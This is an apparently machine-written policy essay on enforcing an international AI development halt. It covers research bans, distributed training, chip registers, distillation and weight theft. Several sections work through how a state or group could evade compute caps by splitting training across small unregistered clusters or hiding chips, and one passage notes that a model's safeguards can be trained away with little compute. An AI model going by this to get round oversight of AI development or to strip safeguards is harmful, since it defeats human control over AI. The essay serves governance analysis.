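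Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code of monitored runs, the one check that wouldn't depend on what people tell them. These runs could use only methods from an agreed list, so any other method would be evidence of forbidden research, much as an unexplained isotope can reveal undeclared nuclear work. But a careful violator would keep the new method out of any run that inspectors could see.

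### Why reprocessing was easier to ban

The JCPOA also banned research on reprocessing, a narrow activity that requires irradiated material, shielded rooms called hot cells, and tools that few other industries buy. Inspectors could count the fuel and visit the hot cells, and the deal limited the cells' size. By contrast, a researcher looking for a better way to train language models can use a small cluster that nobody has to register, and the same machines have many legal uses.

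Even the nuclear restrictions were hard to enforce against small experiments. Iran's plutonium experiments ended in 1992, and Iran did not admit to them until 2003. They did little damage, because knowing how to separate a tiny amount of plutonium doesn't provide the several kilograms a bomb needs. A hidden discovery in AI could matter much more, because whoever has it can apply it at once to every chip they control and can pass it to someone else in a short file.

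Nuclear secrecy is a closer precedent for the draft. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. It is still unclear whether this rule is constitutional. A magazine challenged it in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A law against teaching or publishing AI methods would probably face the same challenge, with many more people willing to bring it.

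Some precedents relied less on punishment. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In the 1990s an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. A large government could easily afford to pay a few hundred leading AI researchers to do something else, though it would have to compete with some very high salaries.

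### Objections to research restrictions

Opponents can object first to the loss of free inquiry. The draft would make it illegal to study and teach a large part of computer science because of a danger that many researchers think unlikely. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a halt requires it. If capability comes from both compute and algorithms, limiting one still lets the other increase capability. They also fear a breakthrough with little warning, since by the 2024 estimate the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

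This reply works against anyone who accepts that AI must stop near its present level for decades, since they can't easily reject limits on research. But a cap meant for two or three years would last that long without such limits if algorithms improve at the slower estimated rates, so its supporters can reject them.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, with its many researchers and chips, but admit that a few people using common hardware might escape notice. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may keep foreign inspectors out of classified programmes. Even an honest state could not then prove that its classified programme was harmless.

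The draft responds mainly by encouraging whistleblowers to come forward, offering them and their families protection from retaliation and asylum abroad. Scher and Thiergart also consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to work, since both have strong precedents. A group of five friends has far fewer potential informants than a secret programme of a hundred people, and the catalogue of innovations that took little compute gives negotiators reason to worry about groups that small. Such a group would still need chips to turn its discovery into a powerful model.

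Restrictions could also hurt research into making AI safe, because safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helps developers make models behave as intended. Barnett also lists it among the post-training techniques that have brought substantial algorithmic progress. A strict office might ban the next such method. If the office were lenient, laboratories might win approval for almost anything by labelling it safety work.

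Researchers might learn more about controlling advanced systems if they could study more advanced ones. Scher and colleagues partly agree, since they think more capable systems would have a better chance of solving the safety problem, but they answer that building those systems creates the danger the research is meant to remove. They want restrictions as narrow as possible and count on a long halt to give safety researchers time. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much those researchers could do with existing models, which nobody can know in advance. The controlled research category at least lets the office permit useful work while limiting its spread.

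### When AI systems do the research

All these measures depend on people doing the research. Interviews, employment records and whistleblower protection would matter much less if AI systems could take over most of it. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective in that case. A government could run a secret programme with a few trusted staff, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might report it.

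The MIRI draft is exposed to this because it lets registered chips keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. They also noted that some large technology companies already claimed that AI wrote a substantial share of their code, and that independent experts' median forecasts for AI automating its own development ranged from 2028 to 2033. Outsiders can't readily check the companies' claims, and a company that sells AI benefits from a high figure. Writing code is also only part of research, and a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence that AI chose the questions or judged the results.

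If AI systems became good researchers, each improvement could help them find the next one faster. Epoch AI explains that whether this process accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much extra progress a given increase in effort produces. The process accelerates by itself if the returns are above 1 and slows to a stop if they are below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Some assume that software improves only threefold a year, and a higher rate would make acceleration more likely.

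Compute might still hold the process back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit it. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then achieve little until developers could do larger training runs, which a cap would prevent. The paper also says that automated researchers might get around this by concentrating on methods for small runs. Epoch AI finds the argument that compute is a bottleneck suggestive, but considers the evidence for it shaky.

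A cap that relied on this bottleneck would be risky, so inspectors would need to know what the permitted chips were doing. Barnett describes two approaches. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, in the tasks people give to models, or they could check that chips run only approved models. The first is harder, because a request to speed up a program looks much the same whether the program trains a language model or forecasts the weather.

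Scher and Thiergart suggest a third approach, in which developers train models to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. In 2024 they thought that a few years of research could probably make this work for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Developers would have to put it in place before those more capable systems arrived, and it would protect only against people using models from participating developers.

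## Training spread over many small sites

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs, and distributed training lets the violator spread those chips over many sites. A developer trains one model on separate groups of chips joined by ordinary network links, and if every group is small enough, nobody has to register any of them. The MIRI draft lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100s without registering them, so the effectiveness of its cap depends partly on how well many such clusters could train a model together.

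*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how large cloud companies might train this way by linking their own data centres, and how communities of volunteers might do so over the internet. Governments also have to worry about a state that secretly breaks an agreement. Such a state could use the same methods, but the published results come from companies and volunteers.

### Why the chips usually sit in one building

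During training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's parameters to reduce its errors. In a large run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the batch. They have to average their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical. The Transformer news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips therefore communicate constantly. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so developers put them in one place and connect them with very fast cables.

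Large training runs are easy to find because their need for fast cables keeps them in one conspicuous building. Developers who could train without those cables would no longer need such a building.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to exchange updates much less often. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and most later work builds on it. A round of training goes as follows:

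1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, where H can be several hundred.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round and sends that one combined change.
4. An outer step averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site for the next round.

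If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θᵢ is site i's model at the end of it, and there are k sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with an outer step that also has momentum, so it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds.

*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) notes that a single exchange sends exactly as much data as the exchange in one ordinary training step. Total traffic falls because the exchange happens only once every H steps. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 4 bytes for each parameter's change, one full update is 280 GB. The table is for a run of 100,000 steps that take ten seconds each.

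| | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 100,000 | 200 |
| Data each site sends over the run | 28,000 TB | 56 TB |
| Average rate | 224 gigabits per second | 0.45 gigabits per second |

The higher rate requires the links used inside and between data centres, but a good commercial internet connection can handle the lower rate even if the updates aren't compressed.

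### What the experiments found

The first DiLoCo experiments were tiny by current standards. Eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters, exchanging changes every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and time. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 made the result only 2.9 percent worse.

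Adding workers helped much less. Going from 8 to 64 used eight times as much compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was small and had already seen a lot of data, so larger models may gain more. Still, a site that joins a run doesn't necessarily improve the result in proportion to the computing power it adds.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how the penalty changes with model size. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, dividing the same total amount of data among one, two, four or eight copies of the model that exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher the loss was than in ordinary training.

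| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues predicted from their results that DiLoCo would beat ordinary training for larger models. DiLoCo did so at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

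Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so making up a 1.1 percent difference in loss takes noticeably more compute. In the same experiments, growing an ordinarily trained model from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times as much compute and lowered the loss by 5 percent. At that rate, training with eight copies would need roughly a quarter more compute to match the loss of ordinary training. This is a real expense for a company, but it would hardly stop a government that had decided to break an agreement.

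A Google team's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that doesn't require sites to keep pace with each other. Each site sends pieces of its model to a central synchroniser, which waits only for a minimum number of sites and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. The team simulated a run on 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails roughly every 13 seconds. The system spent 40 percent of its capacity on useful work when it trained as a single unit, even with software that works around failed chips, and 86 percent when it was split into 16 independent parts. The real training runs used only thousands of chips, and the team reports that the models were about as good as conventionally trained ones.

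Google wanted to keep large runs going when hardware fails, as any big developer does. The MIRI draft would restrict research on training outside monitored facilities, but the same methods are useful inside them. The work also makes enforcement harder, because a run that can continue when a site loses power can also continue when police shut a site down.

### Runs over the open internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger training run. The model has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join or leave during training. A blockchain coordinated the work, and a scoring system checked whether each participant's update improved the model. Participants exchanged updates every 30 training steps, compressing them to less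 than 1/146 of their full size, from about 290 GB to about 2 GB.

The next table compares this run with two earlier runs over the internet and two in ordinary data centres. The compute figures use the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
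|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

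Covenant-72B matches the two data-centre models on this test and falls slightly behind both on some others. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the shortfalls to differences in data and training recipes. By the same reasoning, newer and better data may have helped Covenant where it did well. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so the run showed that the method works at a respectable size but was nowhere near the frontier.

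Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, still listed Covenant in spring 2026 as the largest published decentralised training run. It used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the compute used in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate, they would close the thousandfold gap in a little over two years if the frontier stood still. Epoch AI's analysis nevertheless concludes that decentralised developers probably won't gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, although training at that scale is technically feasible. Volunteers would have to pool far more chips than they have so far, and Covenant already had to lengthen its training schedule because fewer participants contributed than expected.

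Large companies have the chips but little reason to spread them out. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run drawing 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centres before they try this. Each site would draw about 800 megawatts, far too much to hide.

For an agreement with a low cap, the relevant measure is how close open-internet training runs are to the cap, rather than to the frontier. Covenant-72B used nearly half the compute at which the MIRI draft bans training. On Epoch AI's growth trend, an open-internet run would cross that threshold about three months after Covenant-72B.

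### Why the registration line is at 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s by working out what a single cluster could do. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers often use for training. They assume that a run gets half of that in practice, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. Sixteen chips then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

- 10²² FLOP ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
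- 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

These times apply to one cluster working alone. If clusters could cooperate without any losses, the time would fall in proportion to their number.

| Size of run | One cluster of 16 H100s | Clusters needed to finish in a year, without losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days | 1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban begins) | 2 years | 2 |
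| 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 years | 20 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (frontier run) | 1,000 years | 1,000 |

Two clusters are enough to break the ban within a year, so the 16-H100 threshold is a weak defence of the cap. It is a much better defence against a frontier model, which would take a thousand sites and in practice many more. An agreement most needs to stop runs that go far past the cap, because a model trained with just over 10²⁴ FLOP would be weaker than many already public, at least with today's methods.

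Part of this has already been done publicly. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s at 14 sites, or eight per site, which is half the draft's registration limit. The run used six times the compute at which the draft would require inspectors' approval. Covenant's participants would have found it harder to avoid registration, because eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, according to Rahman's figures for Nvidia's servers of that generation.

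The draft's limit on a training run covers the whole run, wherever the chips are, so splitting a run among small sites does not make it legal. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together" at any speed. A developer who used several small clusters for a forbidden run would break at least two rules, but detecting this would be difficult.

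Plans that rely on spotting large data centres have a similar problem at a larger scale. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could join others in a large run. Suppose a government divided 100,000 chips among 20 such sites. Each site would draw about 5 megawatts, half the draw of the smallest sites that satellites can reliably pick out. Suppose also that dividing the chips made the run 30 percent more expensive. The penalty that Charles and colleagues found for eight copies makes that figure plausible, but their models were trained with thousands of times less compute than a 100,000-chip run would use. If the figure is roughly right, the extra cost would be small to a government that thinks the model would give it a decisive advantage.

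Rahman concludes from his own model that runs split among clusters below the registration line could exceed every training limit that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed. This is an extrapolation above the scale of Covenant-72B. He fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies, but in most of his larger cases the biggest loss comes from averaging many copies. The conclusion is much better supported for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP than for one of 10²⁶.

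### Lower limits on cluster size and memory

One response is to lower the registration limit, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible revision. Halving the limit doubles the number of sites a violator needs, but it also subjects many more innocent owners to the rules. A standard server holds eight H100s, so with a limit of 8, a laboratory with two servers would have to move them to a monitored facility or use them remotely. Barnett warns that lower limits make tracking harder and more intrusive.

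Rules that cover smaller sites are more useful but also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding a site with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They suggest that countries could start with the largest sites and move to smaller ones in stages as their inspectors gain experience, though this would give a government more time to hide its smaller sites.

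A limit on memory burdens bystanders less. In DiLoCo's basic form, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model and the working data for training it, so memory constrains a small site long before time does. But chips differ in how much memory they have for their speed, so a limit on speed alone allows some clusters with three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman proposes also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

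Rahman estimates that the 1,280 GB limit would cut the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would remain exempt. Rahman presents the limit as an amendment to the MIRI draft, but the draft's definition of a cluster already includes the same limit.

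A 50 percent increase in cost won't deter a state by itself. The larger number of sites probably matters more, since each one needs equipment, electricity and people, and gives investigators another chance to detect the training.

### Finding dispersed training

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

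| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | high | low | extreme | no |
| Monitoring by internet providers | very low | very low | medium | no |
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low | yes |
| Memory limit | medium | medium | low | yes |
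| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |

He doesn't rate any of them "high" against a state. These are one researcher's judgements, but he is at MIRI, which has strong reason to want the draft to be enforceable.

Network traffic is a poor signal of training spread over many sites. The sites have to exchange data, but DiLoCo makes that traffic small and infrequent, as the arithmetic above shows, and since most internet traffic is encrypted, a provider can't read what it carries. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns, though he thinks competent adversaries might defeat this. Slowing everybody's internet connection enough to hinder this training would be prohibitively expensive.

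Limits on network links make more sense inside registered data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to anything else. The chips could still answer users' questions, since text requires little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the updates that training requires. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. The limit would keep declared chips out of a distributed run but would not affect undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to account for the newest training methods when setting it, since a link too slow for ordinary training may be fast enough for compressed DiLoCo updates.

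A chip register addresses undeclared sites more directly. Distributed training wastes some compute, so a violator needs more chips than a single large data centre would, and has to hide them all from the register. Under the MIRI draft, each country would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in its registrable clusters and update the list every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips would stay on the list until officials certified their destruction. For loose chips outside such clusters, countries would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues don't expect many of these chips to be missing once countries have registered their clusters.

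That may be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of frontier chips have no known owner, though building permits, informants and whistleblowers might help to trace them. A frontier training run on 1,000 clusters of 16 H100s each would need 16,000 chips, and more to make up for losses. Most of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about, but even if only 200,000 chips were untraced, 16,000 would be 8 percent of them.

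Chips whose location could be verified would help. Servers in known places would time how long a chip takes to respond, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. If many chips stopped responding, that would also be a warning. But existing chips lack the necessary security. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a version of this system that could withstand a state secretly trying to cheat, and think that adding it to existing chips might take another one or two years.

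Intelligence agencies would have to find the sites the register misses, and the more sites a violator uses, the more likely they are to find at least one. Suppose investigators have a 1 percent chance of finding any given site within a year, independently of the others. A violator with two sites has a 98 percent chance of keeping both hidden, and with 20 sites the chance is still 82 percent. With 1,000 sites it is about 1 in 23,000. The real chances aren't independent, because sites share suppliers and staff, but that probably makes things worse for the violator because one discovery can lead to the rest. Small breaches of a low cap might well go unnoticed, but a secret frontier run on clusters of 16 would be very hard to hide.

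The first lead would most likely come from an insider. A thousand sites need many more installers and technicians than one data centre, and any of them could report what they saw. Rahman thinks whistleblower programmes would work well against companies but poorly against states, whose employees are harder for a foreign programme to reach. Challenge inspections, which inspectors carry out at short notice, are useful only when inspectors have a lead. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites at a rate of 18 a year. At that rate, visiting a thousand sites would take more than 50 years, even if inspectors knew all the addresses.

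*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a network of independent participants has no off switch, because a regulator has no single operator to go to. This is true of the method in general but less true of Covenant-72B, whose participants exchanged their updates through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare. A court order to Cloudflare would presumably have interrupted that run, but this option would not exist against a secret state programme.

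The same paper discusses Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over practically all computing. The paper accepts that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. Mueller's argument would be right if ordinary computers were enough for a large run, but for now such a run needs thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories, and governments can regulate those chips without regulating every laptop.

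### Chips and heavy water

The limit on Iran's heavy water worked in a similar way. If inspectors could account for the whole stock, they could be fairly sure that no hidden reactor of the Arak type was running, even without knowing where to look for one. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hunting for data centres for much the same reason, since a training run needs the chips whether it takes place in one building or a thousand.

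Chips are easier to control than heavy water in one respect. Iran made its own heavy water, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret chip factory infeasible at present because it would have to be so large and complex.

In other respects, chips are much harder to control than heavy water. A reactor with a tenth of the heavy water it needs doesn't run at all, but a tenth of the chips can still do a tenth of the training, or take ten times as long to finish the same run. Iran's declared sites also needed only 130 tonnes of heavy water, so the JCPOA could treat anything above that as surplus. Businesses have a legitimate use for nearly every AI chip, so governments have no comparable surplus to remove.

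Inspectors would also need to count chips much more accurately than they needed to measure Iran's heavy water. An error of 1 percent in a stock of 130 tonnes of heavy water is 1.3 tonnes, about 2 percent of what the new core at Arak would have held. Inspectors could have missed that much without any danger. An error of 1 percent in the 20.2 million frontier chips made so far is about 200,000 chips. If these were as fast as H100s and worked together without losses, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

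If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would slowly shrink as chips wore out. But better training methods would let the remaining chips do more. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a hidden stock that loses half its chips over two years can still do four and a half times as much at the end as at the start.

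## Models that already exist

A cap on new training does not affect models that developers finished before the agreement, so a government with a small hidden stock of chips can start from one of those. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are above the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, and anyone can download them.

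Whoever has such a model can train it further, let it work longer on each problem, or pass it on.

### Further training

After pretraining, developers usually improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives figures for one such run. The larger of its two models has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Reinforcement learning then cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6. The paper's timeline covers 30 steps of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens each. By the same rule, those steps took 2 to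 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent of the pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning explains only part of Xiaomi's progress, though. The company's previous model scored 19.0 on the same test, so about three quarters of the improvement came from earlier stages of training.

The estimate also leaves out the work of generating and grading the attempts, which took more than half the budget. A count based on the total bill is much higher. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, $2.6 million buys about a million H100 hours, enough for nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. Chips run far slower than that when generating long answers one token at a time, so the true figure is probably closer to the lower estimate. But the draft's limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, falls between the two estimates, so an agreement would have to define exactly which operations count.

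*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual learning of frontier models, counts compute by the EU's method, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, speed and utilisation. The count includes the chips used to judge the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The table compares the paper's totals with Xiaomi's run, on the assumption that all the compute went into existing models.

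| Further training | FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | no permission needed |
| Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, without generation and grading | 2–3 × 10²² | inspectors must approve |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | 1.6 × 10²³ | banned |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 4.6 × 10²³ | banned |

*Thomson* describes another model in the Snowdon series as a "value re-alignment" model. If developers can change a model's values with about 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP, a compute limit won't stop people from training away the model's safeguards.

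Scher and colleagues set a separate ceiling because many existing models are public. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can hope to stop large modifications. The draft counts any training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, so a developer could not continue pretraining an old model up to the higher limit.

The draft sets the ceiling for each run and doesn't specify whether successive runs on one model add up. A developer could therefore train one model in ten runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which would need permission. Negotiators could cap the total instead, but inspectors would struggle to reconstruct the history of a model that had passed through unregistered clusters. The limited memory at unregistered sites offers some protection. Rahman estimates that a site below the registration limit could train a model of at most about 91 billion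 parameters, and the largest open models are ten times that size.

Post-training may also come to need more compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of a fixed compute budget to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a model of 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one of 680 million. If that holds for much larger models, the ceiling would prevent most of the post-training developers would want to do, since 10²³ FLOP is only 0.02 percent of a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶. However, the models tested were tiny, and Xiaomi gained 14 points with a far smaller share.

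*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after pretraining together triple efficiency each year. At that rate, a model that existed when an agreement began would perform two years later as if its developer had used nine times the compute. The estimate is rough and based on a short record, but even half that rate would matter under a cap meant to last for decades.

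### Running a model for longer

A model can often do better if it writes out more reasoning before it answers, or if it makes several attempts and keeps the best. If it solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time. Repeated attempts help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that can be checked by running tests.

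During Xiaomi's training, scores and the number of tokens the models used generally rose together, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from longer work. Xiaomi also found that penalising successful but needlessly long solutions helped the model generalise.

A training cap doesn't count any of this computation. The MIRI draft's controls on methods also leave out techniques such as prompting, which don't change a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs.

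The draft's registration limit wouldn't prevent it either. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte (TB). A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that nobody has to register, has 1.28 TB of fast memory, so those models just fit. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. At 1 percent of the speed the draft assumes for training, such a cluster would produce about 1,900 tokens a second with a model like Xiaomi's, or 60 billion a year, enough for 400,000 programming tasks of the length Xiaomi used in training.

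A criminal group could do a lot with an existing model on a cluster small enough to stay unregistered. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies around the clock to do AI research would need many more chips. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses take that much compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. The cap on unregistered clusters therefore protects better against mass use of a model than against a single dangerous use.

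Inspectors who checked what registered chips were running would learn nothing about copies of a model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider inference hard to monitor because a monitor has to know about every copy.

### Open release and theft

An open release spreads copies of a model widely at once. How much this matters depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The table compares the results of Xiaomi's larger model with the best result among three closed models that Xiaomi tested: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

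| Test | Xiaomi's open model | Best of the three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 53.1 | 50.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.9 | 49.0 |
| ExploitGym (developing cyberattacks) | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench (stages of a cyberattack) | 47.9 | 78.5 |

Xiaomi made these measurements itself, and the closed models may not have been the best in existence. The open model is close to them on ordinary programming and well behind on cyberattacks, which is safer than the reverse. But cybersecurity made up only 4 percent of its reinforcement learning tasks, so the gap may reflect what Xiaomi chose to train. If so, the gap could close within one model generation. On Xiaomi's internal cybersecurity test, the previous model scored 0 and this one scored 80.2.

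The nearest estimate in months is from Scher and colleagues, who estimate that if the United States had paused alone in 2025, the leading Chinese company would have caught up in about six months. That estimate compares countries, but many of China's flagship models are open (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Rules on release would therefore achieve little unless they applied in China as well as the United States.

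A release rule also has to account for what other people could turn a model into. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if the developer's version is harmless. Testers who followed this definition would have to post-train the model themselves before approving it, and would still have to guess which methods people might invent later. A mistaken release is easier to correct if only a small group has the weights, because authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though nobody could verify that they had.

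Stealing a model's weights has the same result as releasing them, but needs no one's approval. At 1 gigabit per second, 1 TB takes a little over two hours to copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring it closely. They also propose very slow outside links to hinder distributed training, and these would hinder theft too. A group of chips that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 40 kilobytes of text a second, and at that rate 1 TB would take more than nine months to send. Compression would shorten this, and someone with physical access to the building could copy the weights to a disk without using the network.

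### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a model's weights are perfectly secure, others can copy much of what it can do through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, measured how much of a model's training can be recovered from its answers. They trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved everything it wrote. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the saved answers, without telling it which were right. Answers from the last step alone, 0.1 percent of the total, brought the copy to within one percentage point of the reinforcement-trained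 model on three tests. On a set of logic puzzles, the copy was 71.9 points behind before imitating the answers and 0.9 points behind afterwards. A smaller model on a different test needed the answers from the last 50 steps to come equally close.

The researchers conclude that much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into discovering better answers, and that learning from those answers takes little. Under a cap, one large run could therefore give many other developers the same ability while barely adding to their own training compute. The experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, and the copy began from the same model as the original. An outsider who copies a closed model doesn't have that advantage, although Sheng and colleagues report that one model's answers can also train a different one.

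Distilling a rival company's models is already politically contentious. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three American agencies named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Tom's Hardware reports that China rejects the accusations, and relays a claim that an American company, Thinking Machines, used Chinese and other models to generate early training data. The accusers have a commercial or strategic interest, so their claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development deserves more caution than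 the claim that it happens.

Training a model on billions of tokens can take too little compute to reach the draft's limits. For a model like Xiaomi's, training on 5 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth of the compute at which monitoring begins. Those tokens fill about 20 gigabytes as text. The group of chips that would need nine months to leak the model's weights could generate that text in six days as part of its normal service.

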